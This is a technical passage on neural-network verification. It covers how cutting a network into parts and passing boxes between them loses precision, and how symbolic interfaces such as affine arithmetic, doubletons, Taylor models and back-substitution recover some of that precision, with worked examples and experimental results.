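It does show that the looseness comes from how a network computes a function, and that another network that computes the same function can avoid it. Every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network that the tightest layer-wise relaxation bounds exactly. Relaxations that treat neurons separately are more limited. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the triangle relaxation can be exact for convex piecewise linear functions of one variable. But as Mao and colleagues note, it can't be exact for any network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1.

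One such network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Using both inputs to the layer gives the stronger inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which yields the exact bound of 1. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with joint relaxations in mind, but leave practical methods to future work.

### Splitting the input region

The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces such that, for each piece, the set of values entering every ReLU layer is convex. The tightest layer-wise relaxation is then exact on each piece, so the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound across the pieces are exact for the whole region.

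Three pieces are enough for the spiked example. One contains the inputs that give both hidden neurons non-negative values before activation, and it maps to the small triangle. The other two map to line segments from (0, 0) to the tips of the spikes. Each piece gives a lower bound of 1, and none of the three hidden sets contains (1, 1).

The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues compare two procedures that split on one unstable neuron at a time. The first treats neurons separately and stops only when every neuron is stable. The second uses the tightest layer-wise relaxation and can stop as soon as the sets are convex, so in the worst case it never needs more pieces than the first. For a network that finds the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another, the second procedure needs one piece, while the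 first needs 2^(d−1), which is 524,288 for 20 numbers.

Fewer pieces don't necessarily mean less computation. The verifier has to find suitable pieces, and the general result assumes it can compute the exact hull of every layer for each piece. In practice, verifiers that split regions mostly use relaxations that are faster to compute and accept more pieces.

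## How does the loss depend on the number and place of cuts?

All the loss at a cut comes from re-abstraction. Passing on the exact hidden set loses nothing, no matter how many cuts there are, because the output depends on the input only through the values that cross each cut.

This applies only to properties of the output alone. In the small network, for example, y₁ is never more than x₁ + 1. The triangle of hidden values is exact, but it doesn't record which input produced which point. A verifier that has only the triangle and the input square has to allow y₁ = 2 together with x₁ = −1, so it can't prove the property. The interface set would have to include x₁ as well as the hidden values. Ordinary robustness properties don't have this problem because they compare the output with a fixed label or a fixed image.

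Skip connections also add to what the interface must hold. A skip connection carries a value past several layers and adds it back in afterwards, as in every block of a residual network. A cut between two blocks crosses one set of values, but a cut inside a block crosses both the values in the branch and those on the skip connection, and the interface has to record how they vary together. For example, if a block computes x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, its true output range is [−1, 0]. If the verifier cuts the block after the ReLU and passes on x in [−1, 1] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1] as separate ranges, it computes an output range of [−2, 1].

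### How the excess travels to the output

Suppose the cuts divide a network into parts N₁, N₂ and so on. Let Sₖ be the true set after part k, and Iₖ the interface set that the verifier passes on. Three numbers describe the excess:

- dₖ is the Hausdorff distance between Iₖ and Sₖ. Since Iₖ contains Sₖ, this is how far the worst point of Iₖ lies from the nearest true point.
- Lₖ is the Lipschitz constant of part k, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two points.
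- δₖ is the new excess, the Hausdorff distance between Iₖ and Nₖ(Iₖ₋₁), the exact image of the previous interface set.

They satisfy the inequality

dₖ ≤ Lₖdₖ₋₁ + δₖ.

The proof follows one point back through part k:

1. Take any point q in Iₖ. By the definition of δₖ, it lies within δₖ of Nₖ(p) for some p in Iₖ₋₁.
2. This p lies within dₖ₋₁ of some true point s in Sₖ₋₁.
3. Part k stretches distances by at most Lₖ, so Nₖ(p) lies within Lₖdₖ₋₁ of Nₖ(s), which is a true point of Sₖ. Adding the two distances gives the inequality.

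In the small network, we measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. The corner of the IBP box farthest from the triangle at the cut is (2, 2), and the nearest point of the triangle is (1, 1), so d₁ = 1. The second layer can double distances, so the inequality allows an output excess of 2. The actual excess is also 2, because the corner maps to y₁ = 4 and the true maximum of y₁ is 2.

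The verifier starts from the exact input set, so d₀ = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly then gives, after m parts,

dₘ ≤ δₘ + Lₘδₘ₋₁ + LₘLₘ₋₁δₘ₋₂ + … + LₘLₘ₋₁⋯L₂δ₁.

The Lipschitz constants of all the later parts multiply the excess from each cut. Li and colleagues derive an error bound of the same form for their Ising-machine method, which can replace a smooth activation function with upper and lower staircases. If no step is wider than Δ, the error in the classification margin is at most a constant times Δ. The constant is a sum of one term per layer, each multiplied by the Lipschitz factors of the layers after it. The method can therefore settle any problem whose true margin isn't zero if the steps are narrow enough, but a deep network with large factors may need very narrow steps.

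Suppose a network has 15 layers, each layer can double distances, every cut adds an excess of 0.001, and the verifier analyses each part exactly.

| Cuts after layers | Bound on the output excess |
|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 1.056 |
| 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 4.680 |
| 3 only | 4.096 |
| 12 only | 0.008 |

The bound with four cuts is more than four times the bound with two, but most of the difference comes from moving the first cut from layer 5 to layer 3. If every layer preserved distances instead, the position of the cuts wouldn't matter, and the bounds would be 0.002 for two cuts and 0.004 for four. If every layer halved distances, the last cut would contribute the most.

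These are worst-case bounds. The actual excess may be much smaller, because the worst point of an interface set needn't lie in the direction the later layers stretch.

### Why δₖ grows too

In the table, each cut adds the same excess, which is too optimistic. If a set doubles in size, the smallest box around it doubles too, and so does the gap between them. Excess from an early cut therefore carries through the later re-abstractions and also increases the excess they add.

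Suppose the new excess at each cut is at most c times the width of the set that the verifier encloses. For the diamond in the small network, c is ¼, because the diamond is 4 wide and the corner of its box is 1 away from it. If the true set at cut k has width wₖ, the set that the verifier encloses there is at most wₖ + 2Lₖdₖ₋₁ wide, since the excess can extend it on both sides. So

δₖ ≤ c(wₖ + 2Lₖdₖ₋₁),

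and substituting this into the first inequality gives

dₖ ≤ (1 + 2c)Lₖdₖ₋₁ + cwₖ.

The excess from earlier parts now grows by a factor of (1 + 2c)Lₖ per part instead of Lₖ. With c = ¼, it grows 1.5 times per part even if the network stretches nothing (Lₖ = 1). For a true set that stays 1 wide, the bounds are as follows.

| Cuts | If each cut adds 0.25 | If the new excess grows with the set |
|---|---|---|
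| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 28 |

This growth occurs in the chain of random orthogonal layers from the discussion of IBP. With 100 neurons per layer, each extra box made the final one about 8 times wider. If a verifier analyses every part exactly and draws boxes only at the cuts, two cuts make the final box about 64 times too wide, and four make it about 4,050 times too wide. The positions of the cuts make no difference here, because every part is a random orthogonal map.

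A verifier that boxes the set both just before and just after a ReLU loses no more than one that makes only one of those cuts. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and never decreases as its input grows, so it maps a box to a box, and boxing the set just before it gives the same result as boxing the set just after.

### Can an extra cut make the result tighter?

An extra cut can't reduce the loss if the verifier finds, for every part of the network, the smallest box containing the image of the incoming box under that part. Suppose a new cut divides one part, N, into N′ followed by N″.

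1. Up to the start of N, both analyses compute the same box, I.
2. Without the extra cut, the next box is the smallest one around N″(N′(I)). With it, the verifier first replaces N′(I) with a box that contains it, and then encloses the image of that larger set. The second result contains the first.
3. Each later part maps a smaller set to a smaller set, and the smallest box around a smaller set lies inside the smallest box around a larger one. The analysis without the extra cut therefore stays at least as tight all the way to the output.

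The same proof works for exact convex hulls, though even the best analysis with hulls may be inexact. It fails for zonotopes because the zonotopes containing a set generally don't include one that lies inside all the others. A fixed rule for choosing one can also make step 3 fail, as DeepZ's does.

For example, if a neuron's input x ranges over [−2, 2], DeepZ places ReLU(x) between x/2 and x/2 + 1. For the narrower range [−1, 2], it places ReLU(x) between 2x/3 and 2x/3 + 2/3. At x = −1, the lower line is at −1/2 for the wider range and −2/3 for the narrower one. If the next layer computes ReLU(x) − x/2, which is never negative, the wider range gives the exact lower bound of 0, while the narrower range gives a looser bound of −1/6 even though it describes the input more precisely.

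An extra cut can therefore help a heuristic method. In the small network, cutting at the hidden layer and passing on the smallest box proves that y₁ is never negative, which the zonotope for the whole network can't prove. The cut also makes the upper bound worse, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the property to be proved.

The proof also assumes that the verifier can find the smallest box for a part of any length. In practice, it may be able to analyse a short part exactly and a long one only roughly. An extra cut can then gain more precision inside the parts than it loses between them.

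### Bounding every partial network

The best cuts are hard to predict for the method in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021). The method first bounds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. If an output never decreases when any input increases, its extremes occur at two opposite corners of the input box, and evaluating the network there gives the exact range. If the derivative is negative for some inputs, the method swaps the ends of their intervals, and the range is still exact.

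The difficult case is a derivative whose bounds include both signs. The method then chooses the corners by the sign of the bounds' midpoint. To stay sound, it extends the output range at both ends by the largest derivative (in magnitude) of the opposite sign, times the width of that input's range.

A verifier can apply this to the whole network at once or to one layer at a time. In the small network, either can be better, depending on the input region.

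| Input region | Exact y₁ | Whole network at once | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [−2, 4] | [0, 4] |
| x₁ in [2, 3], x₂ in [−1, 1] | [4, 6] | [4, 6] | [2, 8] |

In the first region, either hidden neuron can be on or off, so the whole-network analysis can only bound the derivative of y₁ with respect to x₂ between −1 and 1. Since x₂ has a range of width 2, this widens the interval for y₁ by 2 at each end. Within a single layer, each derivative has a fixed sign, so the layer-by-layer analysis loses precision only by enclosing the hidden values in a box at the cut. In the second region, both neurons are always on. The derivatives of y₁ with respect to x₁ and x₂ are exactly 2 and 0, so the whole-network analysis is exact, while the layer-by-layer analysis loses the cancellation between the two paths from x₂ at the cut.

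The best choice of cuts depends on the network and the input region, so Meyer's algorithm tries them all. For each layer, it bounds the output of every run of consecutive layers that ends there, intersects the resulting boxes and uses the intersection in later calculations. A network with n layers has n(n + 1)/2 such runs, so six layers require 21 calculations and ten require 55.

Meyer states that the result is at least as tight as the method gives for any single choice of cuts. This would follow if a narrower input box never gave looser bounds, but here too it can, so the guarantee may have exceptions, although the intersections are always sound. Take a function that starts at 0, rises with slope 2 until x = 0.1 and with slope ¾ until x = 0.2, and then falls with slope 1 until x = 1. On [0, 1], the method gives a lower bound of −1. On [0.1, 1], the midpoint of the derivative bounds becomes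 negative, so the method starts from the right end instead of the left and gives a looser bound of −1.2.

Meyer tested the method on three digit classifiers with 250 images each. Its output boxes were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's. The method did less well with depth against CROWN, which bounds neurons by linear functions traced back to the input. Its bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's for 70% of the images with two hidden layers, 54% with four and 16% with six. On the six-layer network, the method took 69 seconds per image, compared with 10 for CROWN and 0.025 for IBP. On 1,000 larger random ReLU networks, it matched or beat CROWN in only 0.1% of cases. Trying every arrangement of cuts therefore recovers much of the tightness that IBP loses, but every arrangement still passes boxes between parts.

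The boxes also keep growing with depth. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extends the method to networks whose weights and biases are known only to lie in intervals. With 20 neurons per layer, the average width of the output box was 21 for one layer, 201 for two, 2,144 for three and 44 billion for ten. Part of this growth is real, because uncertain weights also enlarge the true output set.

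### Where CoVeNN places its cuts

CoVeNN, the verifier that Duong and colleagues describe in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, passes a box at every cut. It chooses the number of parts automatically and uses four rules to place the cuts:

1. Cut at the input of a layer, so that each part has a form that existing verifiers accept.
2. Cut where the fewest values cross, which keeps the interface small.
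3. Prefer later cuts, which make the computed interface set less imprecise.
4. Make each part as large as the underlying verifier can handle, so that there are as few parts as possible.

The second rule favours cuts between residual blocks over cuts inside them. It also favours cutting autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it, at the narrow middle layer, because few values cross there. But a box around those values may still fit loosely, and if the layers after the cut are very sensitive to them, even a small excess can become a large one at the output.

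The error recursion supports the fourth rule, and also the third if the later layers stretch distances. If they shrink distances, an early cut may cause less loss. None of the rules uses the weights, so CoVeNN places cuts without distinguishing these cases. The rules can also conflict, since the latest cut that fits in memory may not be where the fewest values cross.

After computing a first set of boxes, CoVeNN tries to tighten them. It samples the values that each part produces, picks a box between the one around the samples and the one already proved, and runs the underlying verifier to try to prove it. If the proof fails, CoVeNN uses whatever bounds the verifier established. It repeats this for up to four rounds.

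### CoVeNN's results

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness problems, 20 for each of three autoencoders and four residual image classifiers. Each problem had a one-hour time limit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many problems each method verified. In these runs, CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, which also did best among the tools that don't cut the network.

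| Network | Layers | Parts | CoVeNN | Without refinement | NeuralSAT, uncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 1–2 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
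| Total | | | 95 | 45 | 14 |

CoVeNN never used more than three parts, even for the network with 110 layers and about a million neurons. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, it proved 59 problems instead of 95. Almost all the difference came from two of the autoencoders, whose upsampling layers α,β-CROWN supports less well. On the four classifiers, the totals were 49 and 51.

These results show that cutting can make large networks verifiable, but not that cuts are harmless. The uncut tools mostly failed because they ran out of memory, so their scores of zero don't measure their precision. NeuralSAT verified as many problems as CoVeNN on the classifiers it could handle whole, which had three, six and nine blocks and ten problems each. That agreement isn't evidence about cuts either, because CoVeNN may not have cut these classifiers. It left the six-block one whole in the main experiment,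 and its fourth rule suggests that it would do the same with any network that fits.

The runs without refinement come closer to measuring the loss at a cut. On the 18-block classifier, CoVeNN proved 9 properties with its first boxes and 18 after tightening them, so at least nine true properties went unproved at first only because the boxes were too loose. The refinement tightened only about 6% of the neurons on average and narrowed their ranges by about 5%. On the wide autoencoder, it tightened 81% of the neurons and narrowed their ranges by 21%, and CoVeNN went from proving no properties to proving 19.

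On the classifiers with 12 and 36 blocks, refinement added no proofs, and 18 of their 40 problems remained unsolved. Nobody knows whether those properties are false or the analysis was too loose to prove them. The same is true of all 42 problems that no tool in the study could solve. One could measure the loss from cutting directly by forcing CoVeNN to cut networks that a verifier can also handle whole, and counting the proofs that disappear.

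How often a network needs cutting depends on how much memory the uncut verifier uses. The limit on graphics memory hasn't changed much. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools again had at most 24 gigabytes. α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth out of 13, so both tools that CoVeNN builds on are still among the strongest.

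Software can make better use of the same card. Singh and colleagues report that auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, uses 1.3 times as much peak memory as Scepter, and that another system, Neuton, uses 2.6 times as much. Scepter also finishes analyzing networks on which those systems run out of memory.

A verifier can also spread one analysis over several processors. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts techniques for training large models in which each processor stores only a share of the weights. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, not counting the verifier's bounds. Dividing the storage this way doesn't by itself require re-abstraction.

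## How can dependencies be kept symbolic across a cut?

At a cut, instead of a plain set, a verifier can pass on formulas that express each hidden value in terms of earlier variables, usually the network's inputs. It then substitutes these formulas into the calculations for later layers, so terms can cancel before it computes any range.

The small network without its ReLUs shows the difference. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and its first output is y₁ = h₁ + h₂. Suppose we cut the network at h.

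- With a box as the interface, the later part receives two separate ranges, [−2, 2] for h₁ and [−2, 2] for h₂. Their sum lies in [−4, 4].
- With a symbolic interface, the later part receives the two formulas and the input ranges. It computes y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. This range is exact and half as wide.

A symbolic interface is a relation, which means a set R of pairs (x, h). The assume-guarantee rule needs only a small change:

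*If (x, N₁(x)) is in R for every x in A, and N₂(h) is in G for every pair (x, h) in R, then N₂ after N₁ maps A into G.*

For a property of the output alone, only the values of h that appear in R with at least one x matter. In the example, these values form the diamond |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2, which is the exact reachable set. A verifier that passed on this diamond as a polytope would therefore also get [−2, 2]. The formulas help because they describe a much tighter shape than a box, and later linear layers can process them exactly by matrix multiplication. A verifier can also use them to prove statements that compare the output with the input, such as y₁ = 2x₁, which it can't do with a plain set of hidden values.

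Affine arithmetic, doubletons, Taylor models and back-substitution all use such formulas. They differ mainly in how they handle the errors that activation functions add.

### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic writes every value as

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + a_pε_p,

where the ε's are noise symbols in [−1, 1]. The values of a whole layer then form a zonotope, and linear layers and ReLUs act on it as described earlier. At a cut, the important requirement is that each symbol keeps its identity, so that ε₁ stands for the same unknown in the earlier part, in the later part and on any skip connection between them.

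The block that computes x − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1] has a true range of [−1, 0], but passing x and ReLU(x) across the cut as separate ranges gave [−2, 1]. DeepZ's formula for the ReLU is ¼ + ½x + ¼ε, where ε is a new symbol with values in [−1, 1]. If both formulas cross the cut and x is the same variable in each, the difference is ½x − ¼ − ¼ε. This lies in [−1, ½], which removes three quarters of the excess width.

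Krukowski and colleagues use affine arithmetic with a different line for the ReLU. If a neuron's input ranges over [l, u], their line rises from 0 at l to λu at u, so its slope is λ², where λ = u/(u − l) is DeepZ's slope. For the range [−2, 2], the output formula becomes ¾ + ¼x + ¾ε, compared with ½ + ½x + ½ε for DeepZ. The output range shrinks from [−1, 2] to [−½, 2], but the output depends less on the input and more on the new symbol. In the small network with its ReLUs, y₁ gets the range [−½, 3½], which is as wide as DeepZ's [−1, 3].

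Affine arithmetic keeps every linear dependence on the inputs and on the errors from earlier neurons. It drops the dependence of each new error on the inputs, and it needs a new symbol for every unstable neuron.

### Doubletons

A doubleton has a fixed number of symbols. It describes the hidden values as

x̂ + Cr + Qq,

where x̂ is the centre, r is the deviation of the input from its own centre, and q collects all the errors so far. Both r and q range over boxes. The matrix C records how the hidden values follow the input, and the columns of Q are the directions in which the method stores errors.

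A linear layer with matrix W replaces C by WC and Q by WQ, which is exact. An activation function takes three steps:

1. Approximate the function by a line for each neuron, and put the slopes in a diagonal matrix D. Shift the centre so that the new errors form a box Δ around zero.
2. Replace C by DC. The dependence on the input stays separate from the errors.
3. Choose a new matrix Q′ for storing errors, and combine the old errors DQq with the new ones. If Q′ is invertible, the new error box is (Q′⁻¹DQ)q + Q′⁻¹Δ.

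Krukowski and colleagues stress that, in the last step, the matrices Q′⁻¹, D and Q must be multiplied together before their product is applied to the box. Otherwise the calculation would wrap the errors more than once.

One proposed choice, Q′ = DQ, leaves the old errors untouched, as in the parallelepiped method for differential equations. Another is the orthogonal matrix from Lohner's QR method, with or without first reordering the columns by the size of the errors. In neural networks, unlike in differential equations, the number of dimensions can change from layer to layer. If this makes DQ non-square, the first choice can't be used.

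A doubleton loses precision in the third step. Suppose the old errors in two neurons fill a diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and the new errors can be up to ½ in each neuron. The exact sum of the two sets is an octagon in which each neuron's error is at most 1.5 and the two errors add up to at most 2.

| Stored error set | Largest error in one neuron | Largest sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
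| Octagon (affine arithmetic) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Larger diamond | 2 | 2 |
| Upright square | 1.5 | 3 |

Affine arithmetic stores the octagon by adding two symbols. A doubleton has to use either the diamond or the square, and the better choice depends on the next layer's weights. In both cases the input term Cr remains exact, so wrapping affects only the errors.

### Experiments with affine arithmetic and doubletons

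Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP, affine arithmetic and doubletons on convolutional networks for the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for 8 × 8 images of digits. Most test points were blends of two images from different classes, chosen near the boundary between the classes. Around each point they drew a box of radius ε, computed bounds on the class probabilities, and averaged the width of the widest bounds over the points. For comparison, they ran each network on 1,000 random inputs from each box and found the smallest box containing the outputs.

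Affine arithmetic and doubletons gave nearly identical bounds wherever both finished. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds were close to the sampled ones and far tighter than IBP's. The gap between IBP and affine arithmetic was largest for networks trained normally. It generally narrowed as the perturbation used in IBP training rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, although the largest perturbations made it harder to train an accurate network. Blanking out half the pixels gave similar results.

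Comparing the affine bounds with the sampled box makes them look looser than they are, because random inputs in high dimensions rarely produce outputs near the extremes. For a linear output with 784 random weights, 1,000 random inputs typically cover only about a twelfth of the true range. The affine bounds are therefore probably closer to the best possible box than to the sampled one.

Doubletons took too long even on the small networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their computing time grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, because each activation step multiplies and factorizes full matrices. The paper recommends affine arithmetic for neural networks, although its computing time depends on how many symbols the input region produces.

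### Taylor models with symbolic remainders

A Taylor model for a hidden value is a polynomial p in the inputs plus an interval I, called the remainder, such that the true value always lies in p(x) + I. The polynomial can represent some of the curvature that would count as error in a linear formula.

For ReLUs, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, use Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. A Bernstein polynomial p of the ReLU never lies below it, and the gap between them is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). Lowering p by half that amount gives a formula with an error of at most p(0)/2 in either direction. With degree 1, this is DeepZ's formula. With degree 2 on the range [−2, 2], it is

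x²/8 + x/2 + ¼, with an error of at most ¼,

which is half the error of the straight line. In the small network it puts y₁ in [−¾, 2½] instead of [−1, 3].

Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic still suffers from wrapping because it treats the remainders as a plain box. A linear layer multiplies the polynomials by W, so their terms can cancel, but it multiplies the radii of the remainders by |W|, as IBP does. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the predecessor of POLAR-Express, avoids much of this wrapping by adapting a technique for differential equations called symbolic remainders.

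Let Wᵢ be the weights of layer i, and let the diagonal matrix Dᵢ hold the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. Instead of multiplying a remainder box by |DᵢWᵢ| at once, the method stores the box and the matrix side by side. After i layers the remainder is

Jᵢ + DᵢWᵢJᵢ₋₁ + DᵢWᵢDᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + … + DᵢWᵢ⋯D₁W₁I₁.

Here Jₖ is the box of new errors from layer k, and I₁ is the remainder of the input. The method multiplies the matrices in each term and takes absolute values only when computing a range. If an error box of radius r passes through the small network's matrix W twice, ordinary arithmetic gives a radius of 4r, while the symbolic remainder gives 2r.

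Symbolic remainders work only for the linear terms of the activation polynomials. To handle a squared or cubed term, the method first evaluates the incoming remainder as an interval, and the resulting error becomes part of Jᵢ. The extra matrices also make computation time grow with the square of the number of layers, whereas it grows linearly for ordinary Taylor models.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. A network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons flew it for 50 control steps. The table shows the width of one variable's remainder after the last step, computed with degree-3 polynomials.

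| Radius of starting set | Ordinary remainders | Symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00052 (273 s) | 0.000065 (251 s) |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 (352 s) | 0.00022 (287 s) |
| 0.2 | 0.0090 (721 s) | 0.0019 (412 s) |
| 0.4 | failed | failed |

Symbolic remainders made the final remainder between five and eight times narrower. They also reduced the total time, because the rest of the analysis runs faster on tighter sets. Bernstein polynomials without symbolic remainders helped much less, narrowing the remainder in the first row only from 0.00052 to 0.00050. For the largest starting set, the analysis finished only with both techniques and degree 4, and it took 1,271 seconds.

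The experiment tests only one network, which has few layers. Errors accumulate over 50 runs of the controller, so the results don't show how much the technique helps in a single pass. The comparison of |A|ᵗ with |Aᵗ| suggests that symbolic remainders would help more in deeper networks, as long as the linear terms dominate.

### Substituting linear bounds back to the input

For each neuron, CROWN and DeepPoly store a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the previous layer's neurons. To bound an output, the verifier uses back-substitution, which starts from the output's formula and replaces each neuron with one of its bounds, layer by layer, until only inputs remain.

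Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, work through an example that begins with the small network. Writing a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ as before, the steps for y₁ are:

1. Start with y₁ = h₁ + h₂.
2. Replace the hidden values by their bounds. DeepPoly uses a ≤ h₁ ≤ a/2 + 1 here, and the same for h₂ with b. This gives a + b ≤ y₁ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2.
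3. Replace a and b by their formulas. Since a + b = 2x₁, the result is 2x₁ ≤ y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. Insert the input ranges, which gives [−2, 3].

DeepPoly also evaluates the bounds at every layer on the way back to the input and keeps the tightest ones. At the hidden layer, h₁ and h₂ are never negative, so neither is y₁, and its final range is [0, 3]. For y₂ = h₁ − h₂, going back to the input gives [−3, 3], but stopping at the hidden layer gives the exact range, [−2, 2].

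The lower bound on a ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and DeepPoly chooses 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. α-CROWN instead adjusts each neuron's slope with gradient methods to tighten the final bound. With slopes of 0 in the small network, back-substitution to the inputs already gives [0, 3] and [−2, 2].

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, write this method as a recursion. Let φₖ(c) be a guaranteed lower bound on c·h over all outputs h of layer k, where c is any vector of coefficients. Suppose that g·z + d is a linear function that never exceeds c·ReLU(z) on the range of the layer's inputs z. Then the verifier can use

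φₖ(c) = φₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + b·g + d,

where W and b are now the layer's weights and added constants. The recursion ends at the input region, where the minimum has a simple formula.

The interface at a cut would then be a procedure for computing φ, not a stored set. The later part of the network supplies the combination of hidden values to be bounded, and the earlier part bounds that combination as a whole. A box bounds each hidden value separately, so combining those bounds can't use cancellation between the values.

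Back-substitution still depends on boxes, because the verifier needs the range of each ReLU's input before it can choose the lines. Loose ranges can make the final bounds much looser, even if the boxes are used only for choosing lines. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes a method that divides the weight matrices between two graphics cards and uses IBP for the ranges inside the divided layers to limit communication. The substitution for the output still goes back to the input. With 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds stayed the same up to rounding for a two-layer network, but moved outwards by 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers and by 750 to 792 with six.

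### Stopping early and summarizing blocks

Computing every range by full back-substitution is slow because every layer needs its own pass back to the input. In a network with n linear layers of up to N neurons, the time grows as n²N³. Zhong and colleagues report that DeepPoly took about 40 hours on ordinary processors to analyse a single image with an 18-layer residual network.

One remedy is to stop back-substitution after a fixed number of layers and insert the ranges already computed there. Terms can then cancel only within each window of layers. Suppose a network has 20 random orthogonal layers of 100 neurons, and the verifier goes back at most five layers at a time. Each window widens the box about 8 times, so the final box is about 4,050 times as wide as the input box. Full back-substitution would widen it about 8 times, and IBP about a billion billion times. The growth is still exponential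 in depth, but the factor of 8 applies once every five layers instead of at every layer.

Zhong and colleagues combine this with block summaries. They divide the network into blocks and back-substitute once within each block to get bounds on its outputs in terms of its inputs. Back-substitution from later layers can then cross the whole block in one step. For the small network, the summary consists of 2x₁ ≤ y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2 and a similar pair of bounds for y₂. This summary is a relational interface in the sense of the modified assume-guarantee rule. Their tool, BBPoly, analysed networks with up to a million neurons in about an hour or less per image.

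Summaries lose some precision. Suppose the network continues with w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) + 1, whose exact range is [1, 5]. Going back layer by layer, the verifier finds w ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2, which gives the range [1, 5.5]. Part of h₂ cancels because it enters y₁ with a plus sign and y₂ with a minus sign. The summary gives the wider range [1, 6] because it bounds y₁ and y₂ separately, which loses this cancellation.

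A plain box with y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [−2, 2] also gives [1, 6], so the summary doesn't tighten the range of this output. It does help with properties that involve the input. For example, it bounds y₁ − x₁ above by 2, whereas the separate ranges of y₁ and x₁ give an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 1.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The strongest current verifiers still combine linear bounds with case splitting. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that fixing a neuron as on or off may not by itself tighten the other bounds, because linear bound propagation treats each neuron independently. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such cases, adds an adjustable multiplier for each fixed neuron to include the restriction in the back-substitution. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses linear constraints that arise during verification to shrink the input region and tighten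 the ranges inside the network. This reduced the number of cases by 96% in some instances.

Chiu and colleagues address a loss that remains in the choice of lines. They consider input changes of limited Euclidean length, so the input region is a ball. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are at least √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and α-CROWN's lines have to be valid over the whole box. The earlier SDP-CROWN adds an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, but a weight matrix usually tilts the true ellipsoid. The new method preserves this tilt by keeping the relation z = Wx + b between a layer's inputs x and the values z that enter its ReLUs.

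On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the new method proved 39.5% of images robust, compared with 9% for SDP-CROWN and 0.5% for α-CROWN. Attacks put the upper limit for any method at 63.5%. The new method took an average of 25 seconds per image, compared with 8 for SDP-CROWN and 2.5 for α-CROWN. On the networks where the gains were largest, it applied the new constraint only to the first layer. It also allowed a wider choice of slopes, which tightened the bounds even without the constraint, so the gain doesn't come from the constraint alone.

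Keeping everything symbolic takes a lot of memory. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for each combination of neuron, output property and case it processes at the same time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that a six-layer digit classifier had 1.5 megabytes of weights but needed about 1.5 gigabytes for slopes. For a large residual network, the figures were about 95 megabytes and more than 4 gigabytes.

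Spreading only the weights over two cards therefore saved no memory in these runs. On wide networks without case splitting, where weights take up a larger share of memory, it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% and did not change the bounds. The paper rejects giving each card its own group of consecutive layers, because every back-substitution has to pass through all of them.

### Errors and symbols that remain

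Symbolic interfaces remove the loss at linear layers, but errors from unstable neurons remain. The results for the small network with its ReLUs show this:

| Formulas | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Affine arithmetic, DeepZ's line | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Affine arithmetic, Krukowski's line | [−½, 3½] | [−2, 2] |
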